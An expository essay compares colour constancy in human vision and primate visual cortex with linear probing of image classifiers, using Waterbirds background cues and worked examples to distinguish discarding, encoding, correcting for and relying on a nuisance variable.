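# Encoding and discounting a nuisance variable: colour constancy in visual cortex and linear probes of vision models

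## What does it mean to discard, discount, encode or rely on a nuisance variable?

Colour constancy is the tendency of surfaces to keep the same apparent colour when the lighting changes. A white shirt looks white both at noon and under a yellowish lamp, although it reflects quite different light to the eye. Vision scientists have studied the effect for more than a century and still disagree about how the brain produces it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem. A network that identifies the bird in a photograph should give the same answer whatever the background, but it is hard to tell from the network's internal activity whether it has discarded the background, corrected for it or come to rely on it.

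A surface's colour is hard to judge because the light it sends to the eye also depends on the light falling on it. Vision scientists call the light falling on a scene the illuminant, and the fractions of it that a surface reflects the surface reflectance. Both can be described in three channels (long, middle and short wavelengths, or roughly red, green and blue), and multiplying them in each channel gives the light sent to the eye. A grey surface that reflects (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) under a yellowish light of (120, 100, 60) sends (60, 50, 30). A tan surface that reflects (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) under a white light of (100, 100, 100) also sends (60, 50, 30). The two scenes can't be told apart from those three numbers alone, and for any other light that is strong enough in each channel, some surface would produce the same numbers.

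The eye's three channels are the cones, three types of light-sensitive cell in the retina. Each type responds to a broad band of wavelengths, so its exact response is an integral. Morimoto (2024), in *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception*, writes the long-wavelength response as l = ∫ L(λ) I(λ) R(λ) dλ, where L is the cone's sensitivity at wavelength λ, I the illuminant and R the reflectance. In Morimoto's example, a purple surface produces responses of 1.00, 0.79 and 0.72 in the long, middle and short cones under orange light, and 0.49, 0.48 and 1.00 under a cool light. Multiplying illuminant by reflectance in each channel approximates the integral well for the smooth spectra of most natural lights and surfaces, though no theorem guarantees it. Cone signals then travel through the thalamus to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and on through a chain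 of areas that includes V4, which researchers have long associated with colour.

### Measuring constancy

To measure constancy, an experimenter shows someone a surface under neutral light, changes the light, and asks them to pick the sample that now matches. A is the surface's colour coordinates under neutral light, and B is its coordinates under the new light. Someone who corrects fully for the light picks the same surface again, which is at B, while someone who doesn't correct at all picks the sample that sends the eye the same signal as before, which is at A. The constancy index is the fraction of the distance from A to B that the choice has moved, so 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. In the arithmetic above, the grey surface's short-wavelength signal drops from 50 under white light to 30 under yellowish light. A person who chose a sample sending 34 would have moved 16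 of the 20 units, giving an index of 0.8 in that channel.

Laboratory measurements of colour constancy range from about 15% to 80%, which is puzzling, since the colours of everyday objects don't seem to change that much when we go indoors. *Color constancy in real-world settings* (Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj, 2024) tested constancy in a more everyday setting. Sixteen people each brought in an object whose colour they knew well. The experimenters took the objects away, and the participants picked the matching chip from 1,600 in an office with coloured filters on its windows. The mean constancy index was 93.9% and the median 99.2%.

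Part of the gap from earlier work comes from the choice of formula. A common alternative divides the distance between the choice and a perfect match by the size of the whole colour shift, then subtracts the result from 1. This counts any memory error as a failure of constancy. When Gegenfurtner and colleagues simulated a perfectly constant observer with ordinary memory noise, that formula gave about 80% on average, close to the ceiling found in earlier work. The fraction-of-the-way version (the Brunswik ratio) gave about 100%, but a choice can lie far to one side of the line from A to B and still score well on it. Both formulas measure a person's choices, not how the brain arrives at them, so a brain that discarded all information about the light could score 1, and so could a brain that measured the light exactly and divided it out.

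### Birds on water

A nuisance variable changes the image without changing the correct answer to the task. The illuminant is one when the task is to name a surface colour, but not when the task depends on the light itself. *Illumination discrimination in the absence of a fixed surface-reflectance layout* points out that the light carries information about the time of day and perhaps the coming weather. A visual system therefore has some reason to retain information about the illuminant.

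A spurious cue is a nuisance variable that happens to correlate with the correct answer in the training data. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to sort waterbirds from landbirds. *SwordBench* (2026) gives the training counts as 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs right, or 95%. It would score 50% on the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds (*Just Train Twice*, 2021).

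Each layer of such a classifier turns the photograph into a list of numbers, called a representation. The final layer, called the head, turns the last representation into an answer, usually by computing a weighted sum. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines probing as taking a model already trained on its own task, recording its representations, and training a second classifier to predict a chosen property from them. In a linear probe, this second classifier has the same form as a typical head and computes w·h + b, where h is the representation and w and b are the weights and offset it learns. The model stays frozen throughout and never uses the probe's output. Neuroscientists do much the same with recordings from neurons and call it decoding. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) discusses the similarity at length.

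A representation encodes a variable if the variable's value can be predicted from it better than chance, and encodes it linearly if a linear probe can do this. A poor linear score does not prove that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a curved probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

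### The four cases

A representation consisting of two numbers is enough to distinguish the possibilities. Let s be the evidence from the bird's shape, positive for a waterbird, and b the evidence from the background, positive for water.

| Case | Representation | What the head computes | Output | Can a probe read the background? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | (s, 0) | first number | s | no |
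| Encoded without effect | (s, b) | first number | s | yes |
| Encoded and used to correct | (s + b, b) | first minus second | s | yes |
| Relied on | (s, b) | first plus second | s + b | yes |

The probe gives the same result in the last three rows, and the output is the same in the first three. The "no" in the first row needs care, because a probe could score 95% at naming the background in the Waterbirds training photographs using only information about the kind of bird. *SwordBench* avoids this problem by comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water when it looks for a background direction, so that the kind of bird stays fixed.

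Two neighbouring surfaces usually share an illuminant, so dividing the signal from one by the signal from the other cancels it. A visual system that kept only these ratios would have **discarded** the colour of the light, because no information about it would remain. For bird photographs, the clearest example is removing every background pixel before the image reaches the network. Later stages cannot recover discarded information if each receives input only from the stage before it. The retina or the raw pixels must therefore already encode, in some form, any variable that a late stage encodes, which neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". Finding a variable at an early stage is thus weak evidence that the stage does anything with it.

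The background is **encoded without effect** when the representation contains it but the head gives it no weight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests that such information may be "leftover" from earlier processing. Belinkov describes a language-model experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues held a property constant throughout the training data, so that it could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's activity into features and ranks them by how closely they align with a probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. Many features that the probe weighted heavily looked like readouts with little influence on behaviour. In colour vision, a person might notice that the evening light has turned orange while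 their visual system gets the colour of the wall from ratios, without using the orange.

**Encoded and used to correct.** Morimoto, Kusuyama and colleagues (2021), in *Human color constancy based on the geometry of color distributions*, describe a common view of constancy in which the visual system first estimates the illuminant and then discounts it. In the opening example, dividing (60, 50, 30) by an illuminant estimate of (120, 100, 60) gives back (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the grey surface. Discounting a variable means removing its effect on the estimate of something else. Both ratios and division by an estimate do this for the illuminant, but only division by an estimate can keep a record of it. There is no ready example with birds, but suppose the units that detect webbed feet also respond a little to ripples. A head could subtract the ripple signal to correct the webbed-feet signal. It would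 then put a large weight on the background, but its answers would still not depend on the background.

A model that relies on a nuisance variable makes more errors when the correlation between that variable and the label breaks. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds in the usual way. It classified every training photograph correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on test photographs when the mix of birds and backgrounds matched the training set. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy was 60.0%.

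Colour vision shows something similar to reliance that is better called leakage. Virtanen, Olkkonen and Saarela (2025), in *The effect of illumination cues on color constancy*, showed observers two computer-rendered scenes in turn and asked whether the central object's surface had shifted towards yellow or blue, and whether the light had. They matched the steps so that a change of surface and a change of light altered the colour of the light reflected from the object equally, so observers could not tell the two apart from the object alone. Changes of light clearly biased the judgements of surface, while observers rarely mistook a change of surface for a change of light. An incomplete correction for the light is enough to cause this kind of leakage, even without a misleading correlation in the observer's past experience, and it gives a constancy index below 1. In the table's terms, the output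 would be something like s + 0.2b. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can produce the same formula, but its training rewarded the extra term.

### Where constancy arises, and whether the brain represents the light

Colour scientists have long argued about where in the brain constancy arises. The traditional candidate is V4. *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices*, a review, cites evidence that V4 cells shift their colour tuning when the illuminant changes, and that damage to V4 impairs constancy but leaves people able to tell colours apart. It also cites constancy effects in V1 and V2, and a brain-imaging study in which activity reflected surface colour progressively more and illumination progressively less from V1 up to V4α, part of the human V4 region.

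Whether the brain represents the illuminant at all is a separate question. If constancy always worked by estimating the light and dividing it out, people who misjudged the light should also misjudge the surface. Virtanen and colleagues found only a weak link between the two. Correctly judging what had happened to the light went with better judgements of the surface only on trials where the light had not changed. This counts against the idea that constancy depends on an estimate people can report. It is weaker evidence against an internal estimate that people can't report, which a questionnaire-style task can't rule out.

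Where visual cortex corrects for the light and whether it encodes the light are separate questions. V1 neurons might correct for the light by comparing neighbouring patches, with no signal anywhere representing the light itself. Or V1 might carry a signal about the light that V4 uses to make the correction. An experimenter who finds stable surface colours in V1 has learned something about where the correction happens, but very little about whether V1 still encodes the light.

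Researchers differ in how well they say the neural mechanisms of colour constancy are understood. Gegenfurtner and colleagues call them "well known", and list adaptation from the retina onward and contrast across edges in V1. Morimoto, in the same year, describes the cortical processing as not yet fully understood, and *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* calls the mechanisms "poorly characterized". These statements conflict less than they seem to. Physiologists have found several mechanisms that could contribute, but it is a further step to show how much of a person's constancy each one accounts for, or what happens to information about the light along the way.

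### What "invariant" can describe

Both fields call a system "invariant" when it handles a nuisance variable well, but the word can apply to three different things. A whole representation is invariant if nothing in it changes with the nuisance variable, as in the first row of the table. A single direction within a representation, meaning one particular weighted sum of its numbers, can be invariant while other directions change. The output can also be invariant, whether or not the representation changes. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish the invariance of a representation from the invariance of behaviour. In recordings from macaques, they also found more invariance within the part of the activity that carries an object's identity than in the activity as a whole.

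A factorised code would produce that pattern. In such a code, two variables change activity along separate, roughly orthogonal directions. The representation (s, b) has this form, since two kinds of bird on two backgrounds give four points that make a square. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) point out in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* that the square can sit at any angle, so no neuron needs to specialise in one variable.

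Their test for such an arrangement is cross-condition decoding, which trains a probe for one variable under one value of the nuisance variable and tests it under another. Suppose s and b each take the values +1 and −1. A bird probe trained only on land photographs learns to split the square down the middle, and the same split works on water. In the correcting code, (s + b, b), the first number on land is −2 for landbirds and 0 for waterbirds, so a probe that uses it puts its threshold at −1. On water the values become 0 and 2, both above the threshold, and the probe labels every bird a waterbird. The model's own head makes no mistakes, because it subtracts the second number. The probe could not learn that subtraction from land photographs alone, because the background never varied.

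A good cross-condition decoding score can also mislead. Decoding also succeeds when the representation has discarded the background, so a second probe, for the background itself, is needed to test whether the representation still encodes it. In the last row of the table, the first number is a perfectly invariant direction for the kind of bird, and a bird probe trained on land would work equally well on water. But the model's own head adds the second number, so its answers shift with the background.

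## Does seeing stable colours require an estimate of the light?

In the 1860s, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing stable colours does require an estimate of the light, which the visual system infers unconsciously and then discounts. Ewald Hering instead attributed colour constancy to sensory adaptation, in which the eye's sensitivity adjusts to the prevailing light without any inference. Foster (2011) notes in *Color Constancy*, a long review, that these two positions were opposed for much of the field's history and that the experiments of the time could not easily decide between them. One reason is that both processes can amount to the same calculation.

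### Dividing by the light

Johannes von Kries proposed in the early 1900s that adaptation multiplies each cone type's response by its own coefficient, which depends only on activity in cones of that type. Coefficients of 1/120, 1/100 and 1/60 would turn the earlier grey surface's (60, 50, 30) back into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), just as dividing by the yellowish light of (120, 100, 60) did. But the rule does not specify how the eye sets the coefficients. On Helmholtz's view, the visual system could compute them from an estimate of the light. On Hering's view, they could arise without such an estimate, as each cone type becomes less sensitive the more light it receives.

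A system of Hering's kind represents the light in a thin sense, because anyone who could measure the three coefficients could work out the light's colour from them. But the coefficients are settings of the cells, and the cells need not pass them on. A later stage that received only (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) could not recover the light's colour. Recordings from monkey retina show adaptation specific to each cone type, as von Kries's rule requires, though Foster describes it as incomplete. One study of human observers found that adaptation had a slow component of about 20 seconds, a faster one of 40 to 70 milliseconds and another of under 10 milliseconds.

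A system that estimates the light has to assume something about the surfaces. A common assumption is that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey. Suppose the grey surface is next to a greenish one that reflects (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Under the same yellowish light, the greenish surface sends (30, 50, 15), and the two signals average (45, 50, 22.5). If the system assumes an average reflectance of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it estimates the light as (90, 100, 45), and the grey surface comes out as (0.67, 0.5, 0.67), a pinkish purple. Another assumption is that the brightest surface is white. That would make the grey surface (1, 1, 1), which is the right hue but far too light.

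People probably use more information than either rule does. Morimoto and colleagues tested a model that estimates the light from the whole distribution of colours and brightnesses in a scene, and compared it with observers who adjusted a patch until it looked white. In two experiments they changed the shape of the distribution without changing the model's estimate, and the observers' settings generally agreed with that estimate. In a third they used some scenes where the model succeeded and others where it failed, and the observers' settings followed the same pattern. But *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* found that models built mainly on global image statistics failed to reproduce the decline in human constancy when cues from a surface's immediate surround are removed.

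David Brainard, Laurence Maloney and others developed the equivalent illuminant model, which lets experimenters measure the observer's estimate of the light. As Bloj and colleagues (2004) describe it, the model assumes that the observer does the constancy calculation correctly but may use the wrong light. The experimenter then looks for the light that best explains the observer's errors. Suppose someone behaves as if the light were (110, 100, 75) when it is really (120, 100, 60). The grey surface then comes out as about (0.55, 0.5, 0.4) and the greenish neighbour as about (0.27, 0.5, 0.2). Both are 9% too high in the long-wavelength channel and 20% too low in the short-wavelength channel. If the model is right, the three numbers that describe the assumed light should account for the errors on every surface in the scene, which makes the model easy to refute.

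The equivalent illuminant is a compact description of a person's behaviour, and a good fit does not show that the brain contains an estimate of (110, 100, 75). Adaptation that stopped partway would leave coefficients of 1/110, 1/100 and 1/75 and produce identical errors.

### Letting the light cancel

A visual system could also avoid the problem by comparing surfaces with each other. Edwin Land built his retinex models on this idea. They divide the light from one area by the light from other areas along a path through the image, separately in the long, middle and short bands. In the example, (60, 50, 30) divided by (30, 50, 15) is (2, 1, 2). Under a white light of (100, 100, 100), the two surfaces send (50, 50, 50) and (25, 50, 25), and the ratio is again (2, 1, 2). In this arithmetic the ratio is the same under any light, so a code made only of ratios discards information about the light.

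The cancellation is only approximate for real cones, because the light can change within the band of wavelengths that a cone responds to. As an exaggerated example, suppose a cone is equally sensitive to just two wavelengths. One surface reflects 0.8 of the first and 0.2 of the second, and its neighbour reflects 0.5 of both. Under a light with intensity 1 at both wavelengths, the two surfaces produce equal responses, a ratio of 1. If the intensities change to 1.2 and 0.8, the ratio rises to 1.12. With natural spectra, the ratio usually changes much less. Foster and Nascimento's simulations, which Foster summarises, found that the ratios stayed constant to within 4% for a standard set of coloured papers under randomly chosen daylights. A later analysis of 30 natural scenes, with 640,000 reflectance spectra from each, found the same figure for a change from yellowish sunlight to very blue skylight.

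People seem to rely on these ratios when they judge whether the light or a surface has changed. Nascimento and Foster showed observers two versions of a simulated change of light. One was physically accurate, so the ratios varied slightly. In the other, the experimenters adjusted the image to keep the ratios exactly constant, which would almost never happen in nature. When asked which version showed the natural change of light, observers systematically chose the adjusted one.

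Ratios alone don't give the colour of any surface. A purple surface of (0.8, 0.4, 0.8) next to a grey one of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) gives a ratio of (2, 1, 2), but so can a grey surface next to a greenish one. A code made only of ratios therefore discards the surfaces' own colours along with the light. It keeps only the relation between those colours, and the stability of that relation is called relational colour constancy.

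To call the first surface grey, the system needs an anchor, such as a rule about which surface counts as white. Land's models had one, and Foster points out that it was in effect a procedure for estimating the illuminant. The two approaches are also hard to distinguish for a more general reason. If a system has the signal of 60 and the reflectance of 0.5, dividing the signal by the reflectance gives the light's value, 120. A brain that kept both the raw signal and a correct surface colour would therefore encode the light even if it had never estimated it.

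Ratios between neighbours can't explain all of human constancy either. Arend had observers adapt to the light and then find the red, green, blue and yellow that had no trace of any other hue. The constancy index averaged 0.68 with other surfaces around the test patch and 0.63 with the patch alone on black. With the patch alone, observers had no neighbouring surface to compare it with, so most of the constancy must have come from their adaptation to the light.

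### Seeing a surface and a light

The pages of a book look yellowish in candlelight, but the reader still sees white paper. According to the scission account, the visual system splits what reaches the eye into layers, one for the surface and another for the light or a coloured filter in front of the surface. Of all the accounts, this one involves the strongest claim about the light, because it implies that people see the light itself.

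Arend and Reeves (1986) showed that people can judge either a surface's material or its apparent colour. They put two patterns of coloured patches side by side under different simulated lights and asked observers to adjust a patch in one to match a patch in the other. Constancy indices were roughly twice as high when observers were told to make the two patches look as if they came from the same piece of paper as when they were told to match hue and saturation. In a later experiment by Reeves, Amano and Foster, the average index was 0.76 when observers judged whether a material had changed and 0.34 when they rated hue and saturation. Differences in instructions probably explain much of the disagreement between older measurements.

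However, people could answer two questions about a patch without seeing two layers, because they might see one colour and infer the other. Tokunaga and Logvinenko avoided both questions by having people rate how different the surfaces looked from each other. When the scene had several lights, describing the ratings took six dimensions, three for the surfaces and three for the lights. The usual three were enough when there was only one light. This is about the best behavioural evidence that people perceive the light as a separate quantity, but there is little more of it. Granzier and Valsecchi (2014) thought the experimental evidence for such multidimensional responses was still limited.

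### How well can people judge the light?

One way to test whether constancy depends on an estimate of the light is to ask people for that estimate. In *Can illumination estimates provide the basis for color constancy?*, Granzier, Brenner and Smeets (2009) lit a three-dimensional scene with one of four coloured lamps. People were very poor at judging the lamp's colour from the light reflected by the scene, but much better at judging the colour of a surface within it, with an average constancy index of 0.84. The experimenters concluded that constancy must come from relationships that are insensitive to the light, rather than from an explicit judgement of its colour.

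Foster reviews more evidence of this kind and judges the estimation hypothesis unlikely to be correct. Making the sky visible in a picture of a natural scene, or adding a large grey sphere that reflected the sun and sky, did not reliably improve constancy. Removing cues did not make it worse either. Observers matched surfaces across lights as well with patterns of two surfaces, neither of them grey, as with patterns of 49 (indices of 0.72 and 0.73), although the light cannot be reliably estimated from two surfaces.

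The result with two surfaces is weaker evidence against an estimate of the light than it looks. Foster argues elsewhere in the same review that matching tasks measure only relational constancy, and ratios are enough for that. An observer who matched by ratios wouldn't need an estimate for the task, but might still need one to name a colour. There is also evidence for an estimate. Yang and Maloney changed only the colour of the shiny highlights in a computer-rendered scene, and this shifted the settings at which a patch looked grey.

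Pearce, Crichton and colleagues (2014), in *Chromatic Illumination Discrimination Ability Reveals that Human Colour Constancy Is Optimised*, measured how well people can tell one light from another. They lit a box of real objects with a light whose colour they could adjust. Observers saw a reference light for two seconds, then two others for a second each, and picked the one that matched the reference. Observers were right 70.2% of the time when the light varied along the range of natural daylight and 74.7% when it varied between reddish and greenish, and they did worst with bluish changes.

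Pearce and colleagues took poor discrimination of changes in the light as a sign of good constancy, reasoning that someone who sees no change when the light changes has perfect constancy. This is a fair measure of whether the whole scene looks the same. But it counts it as a failure when someone notices that the light has turned blue and still sees the paper as the same colour. That is only a failure if good constancy means discarding information about the light, which is the point in dispute.

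The objects in the box also stayed put, so an observer could have succeeded by watching just one of them. *Illumination discrimination in the absence of a fixed surface-reflectance layout* removed that option by having observers compare lights in a simulated room covered in coloured tiles. In one condition, the tiles' colours moved around between views while their average stayed about the same. People then needed a considerably larger change of light to detect a difference, though they still did better than guessing. The shuffling should have had little effect on an observer who could estimate the light well from the average colour.

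The experiment by Virtanen and colleagues gives a more direct test, because its nine observers judged both the surface and the light on the same trial. If they judged the surface by subtracting the change they reported in the light, a mistake about the light would nearly always cause a mistake about the surface. For example, when a change in the illuminant makes the central object reflect bluer light, an observer who wrongly decides that the illuminant is the same would have to conclude that the surface is bluer. But on trials where observers misjudged the light, they were still right about the surface half the time, compared with a third if they had guessed among the three answers (yellower, bluer or no change).

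Changes in the light distorted judgements of the surface most when they cancelled out changes in the surface. If the surface became bluer and the light yellower by the same amount, the object reflected the same light as before, and people often reported that its surface had not changed. To measure this distortion, the experimenters fitted a model whose "reflectance mechanism" responds to a weighted sum of the two changes. When the scene contained only matte objects in a black void, this mechanism weighted the two changes almost equally. Adding a flat grey background directly behind the object improved judgements of the surface but had no detectable effect on judgements of the light. So the background helped people separate surface from light without giving them a better reportable estimate of the light.

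These observers detected changes of light better than changes of surface, the reverse of what Granzier and colleagues found. The task explains the difference, because these observers only had to say which way the light had shifted, and they could tell that from the background without looking at the object. People are bad at naming a lamp's colour from a complicated scene, but they aren't bad at every judgement about the light.

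### Does raw colour come first?

Most accounts of constancy assume that vision first registers the colour that reaches the eye and then works out the surface colour from it. Two experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about this order.

In *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* (2026), Goddard and Remician had ten people search for a toy-like dragon of a particular colour. The screen held between two and sixteen small pictures of a cluttered room, each with a dragon in the middle and seen through a simulated coloured filter. In some blocks people looked for a dragon whose surface was, say, yellow, whatever colour it appeared through the filter. In others they looked for a "local colour", the colour of the dragon's pixels on the screen. If vision extracts a property everywhere at once, adding more pictures should barely slow the search.

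Search for local colour was close to that, while search for surface colour slowed down much more as the number of pictures grew, in every participant. When the same people looked at the pictures one at a time, accuracy at a comparable colour difference was 93.5% for surface colours and 93.0% for local colours, so the slowdown wasn't due to surface colours being harder to tell apart. People also didn't check the pictures at random. In a random search, each extra picture adds about twice as much time when the target is absent as when it is present, because people find a target halfway through on average. Here it added six times as much. The best-fitting explanation is that local colour guided people towards likely candidates, and they then had to attend to each one to see its surface colour.

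When every picture had the same filter, search for surface colour became fast. Foster describes a similar result with lights. When the light over a whole pattern changed, people could spot a surface that had itself changed, almost regardless of how many other surfaces there were. A single light or filter lets the visual system apply the same correction everywhere, or compare each item with the average. When lights or filters are mixed, it first has to work out which parts of the image belong together, and this step may need attention.

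Goddard and Remician varied filters and kept the simulated light white, because they could not otherwise separate surface colour from local colour well enough. They expect the result to carry over to lights, since both problems require the same kind of split, but no one has shown that it does. Their array of sixteen rooms behind sixteen filters is also an unusual scene. *Human color constancy in cast shadows* measured constancy in a more ordinary mixture of lights, with sunlight on part of a scene and only skylight in the shadows, and found it as good in the shadows as under skylight alone. With three observers, it could have missed a modest difference. The two results are compatible, because people who can look straight at a shadow can attend to it.

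In the other experiment, reported in *Colour constancy for an unseen surface*, Norman, Akins and colleagues flashed a coloured shape for 12.5 or 37.5 milliseconds, then showed a ring in the same place, which hid the shape from awareness. People had to name the ring's colour, blue or green, as fast as they could. The shape appeared under a light like direct sunlight, and the ring under a bluer one, like average daylight. The experimenters chose the colours so that the shape had the same surface as the blue ring but sent the eye the same light as the green one. People respond faster to a ring that matches the hidden shape, so their response times could show whether the match depended on the surface or on the light reaching the eye.

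The surface-colour match had an advantage of 25.8 milliseconds with the shorter flash and 31.4 with the longer. On average, people could not tell whether a shape had been shown, although two of the ten could detect the longer flash. The advantage remained when the change of light was unpredictable, so a learned expectation cannot explain it. It also remained when dark borders on the ring removed the contrasts that the ring had shared with the hidden shape, although comparisons with more distant parts of the scene were still possible. Norman and colleagues concluded that people can perceive surface colour without first consciously sensing the reflected colour.

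That claim is narrower than it may sound, and it is compatible with the search results. A cue showed people where the shape would appear, so they were attending to the right place, and surface colour may need attention to a location without needing awareness of what is there. Local colour can also come first in the processing, and be all that is available to guide a search, without ever being the first thing a person experiences.

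### What behaviour can show about the light

People who could tell lights apart while the tiles moved around must have had some information about the light, so human vision as a whole is not a pure ratio code. But failing to tell lights apart does not prove that the visual system lacks this information. De Almeida and Nascimento lit real scenes with a smooth gradient, from yellowish at one end to deep blue at the other, and observers could not detect it unless the scene contained duplicate objects. Their cones must still have responded differently to the two ends, so the information reached the eye. We cannot tell from the observers' answers where it was lost after that, or whether it was lost at all.

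People performed at chance when asked whether a hidden shape had appeared, yet the shape's colour still changed their response times. If a surface colour can affect behaviour without being reportable, an estimate of the light presumably can too. Norman and colleagues cite work by Barbur and Spang in which constancy was no worse when people had no conscious access to the change of light. Helmholtz said the inference was unconscious, so a poor verbal report is not evidence against him.

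Experiments that alter one cue at a time can show which parts of an image matter, but they are less able to show what the brain computes from them. When Yang and Maloney changed the colour of the highlights, the grey settings followed. This could mean that the brain estimates the light, because a highlight usually has the light's own colour, or that it takes a ratio between two parts of the image. Both descriptions involve the same calculation, dividing a surface's signal by the highlight's. They differ in whether any cells still carry the highlight's colour after the division, and finding that out requires recordings from the brain.

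## Do single neurons in V1 correct for the light?

Early recordings suggested that single neurons in V1 don't correct for the light. In the early 1980s, Semir Zeki recorded from single cells in anaesthetised monkeys. Some cells in V4 responded to surfaces of a particular colour whatever mixture of wavelengths those surfaces reflected, but the colour-sensitive cells he found in V1 responded to the mixture itself. Later experiments showed that many V1 cells change their response to a patch when its surroundings change colour, which would partly correct for the light.

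### Wavelength cells and colour cells

Zeki's display was a Mondrian, an abstract patchwork of coloured areas that Edwin Land had used to demonstrate his retinex theory. Three projectors lit it with long-, middle- and short-wavelength light. Changing their settings changes the light that each patch reflects but has little effect on its apparent colour, so a green patch can reflect more red light than green and still look green. The experimenter can also light a green patch at one setting and a red patch at another so that both reflect the same mixture of wavelengths to the eye (Moutoussis, 1996, *Brain Strategies of Colour Perception*). A cell that follows surface colour and prefers green should respond to the green patch at either setting and not to the red one.

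In *Colour coding in the cerebral cortex* (1983) and related papers, Zeki reported that some V4 cells behaved this way, but he found none in V1. The V1 cells, and many others in V4, responded to any patch that reflected enough light of the right wavelengths. Some of these cells are excited by certain wavelengths and inhibited by others, and Zeki (2021) recalls in *A Colourful Experience* that he could turn their responses to a patch of any colour on or off by adjusting the light. The V4 colour cells also needed all three projectors. This makes sense because with a single projector on, the patches differ only in how much light they reflect, and nothing in the image indicates their colour. Moutoussis, who worked with Zeki, later tested wavelength-selective cells in V2, which lies between V1 and V4, and found none that followed surface colour.

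*The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* cites work by Kusunoki, Moutoussis and Zeki as evidence for constancy in V4. They measured which colours a V4 cell responded to most, then measured again after changing the colours of the surrounding patchwork to simulate a new light. Most cells shifted their tuning towards the colour of the new light, which is the direction constancy requires. The grey surface of the earlier examples sends (50, 50, 50) under white light and (60, 50, 30) under yellowish light, so a cell that follows the surface has to move its peak from the first signal to the second. In awake monkeys that had learned to match colours, the cells' tuning shifted by about as much as the animals' choices did.

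### What a double-opponent cell computes

The case for V1 includes brightness as well as colour. In 2001 MacEvoy and Paradiso reported that light from the surroundings makes the responses of V1 cells resist changes in the strength of the illumination. For colour, most theories have relied on double-opponent cells, which compare two types of cone and also two places in the image. Each visual cell has a receptive field, the small region of the image where light drives it directly. In one kind of double-opponent cell, long-wavelength cone signals (L) from the centre of this region excite the cell and middle-wavelength signals (M) inhibit it, and both have the opposite effect in the surround. The response is then roughly

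(L − M) at the centre − (L − M) in the surround.

Suppose the centre falls on the grey surface and the surround on its greenish neighbour. Under white light the two surfaces produce cone signals of (50, 50, 50) and (25, 50, 25), and the response is 0 − (−25), or 25. Under the yellowish light they produce (60, 50, 30) and (30, 50, 15), and the response is 10 − (−20), or 30. A single-opponent cell, which computes L − M without subtracting a surround, would go from 0 to 10 on the grey surface, as if the surface had turned slightly red. The double-opponent response changes much less in proportion, but it still changes because the light multiplies the signals and subtraction can't fully undo a multiplication. If the cell worked with logarithms of the cone signals, the response would be log 2 under both lights, because it would depend only on ratios, as in the retinex models.

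Real V1 cells seem to do something close to subtraction, with some additional processing. In *Neural mechanisms of color encoding in macaque V1*, Tellez, Bartolo and colleagues (2026) found that 110 of 595 cells representing the centre of gaze were colour-tuned. They didn't vary the light, but they found that a weighted sum of the three cone signals across the receptive field explained, on average, 61% of the variance in responses to coloured discs.

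Physiologists long disputed whether primates have double-opponent cells. Conway mapped V1 receptive fields in awake macaques by flashing small spots that changed the signal of only one cone type, and found some double-opponent cells. In *Stable Receptive Field Structure of Color Neurons in Primary Visual Cortex*, Conway (2006) compared these maps with others made on strongly coloured backgrounds. The maps made on coloured backgrounds had the same shape but were about 10% larger. Conway called the cells possible "building blocks" for constancy, and added in a chapter, *Spatial structure of cone inputs to cortical color cells*, that other cues, such as highlights and three-dimensional shape, complement what these cells do.

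### V1 cells on coloured backgrounds

Wachtler, Sejnowski and Albright (2003), in *Representation of Color Stimuli in Awake Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, measured how much the surroundings of a colour affect V1 cells' responses to it. They recorded from 94 cells in two awake macaques while each animal looked at a small fixation point. A coloured square, at least twice as wide as the cell's receptive field, appeared for half a second. On some trials the rest of the screen stayed grey, and on others it took on a weak colour for the same half-second. The square covered the whole receptive field, so any effect of the background had to come from outside the field.

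In 72 of the 94 cells (77%), the response to at least one colour differed between the two backgrounds. About seven cells would have shown such a difference by chance, since each cell had eight comparisons with a 1% false-alarm rate. In 51 of the 72, the response fell when the square's colour was similar to the background's, and in 37 it rose when the square's colour was roughly the opposite. Cells that respond partly to the difference between the square and the background would be expected to show both changes. A blue square differs less from a bluish background than from a grey one, and a yellow square differs more.

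To put a number on the effect, Wachtler and colleagues divided the fractional change in a cell's response by the fractional change in contrast:

index = [(r₁ − r₀) / r₀] ÷ [(c₁ − c₀) / c₀]

Here r is the response, c is the contrast between the square and its background, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the coloured and grey backgrounds. The square had a contrast of 0.15 with grey. When the background changed from grey to a weaker version of the square's hue, with a contrast of 0.10, the contrast between square and background fell by two thirds, to 0.05. A cell that the background didn't affect would score 0, and a cell whose response also fell by two thirds would score 1. The median score was 0.69, so the typical response fell by about 46%.

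In an earlier experiment, eight people judged similar squares, and their perceived colour shifts gave a median index of 0.79. This is close to the figure for the cells, but the comparison is indirect, because it compares monkey cells with human judgements and relies on the assumption that a shift in perceived colour is proportional to the change in response of the cells most strongly tuned to that colour. The cells also varied much more than the people did.

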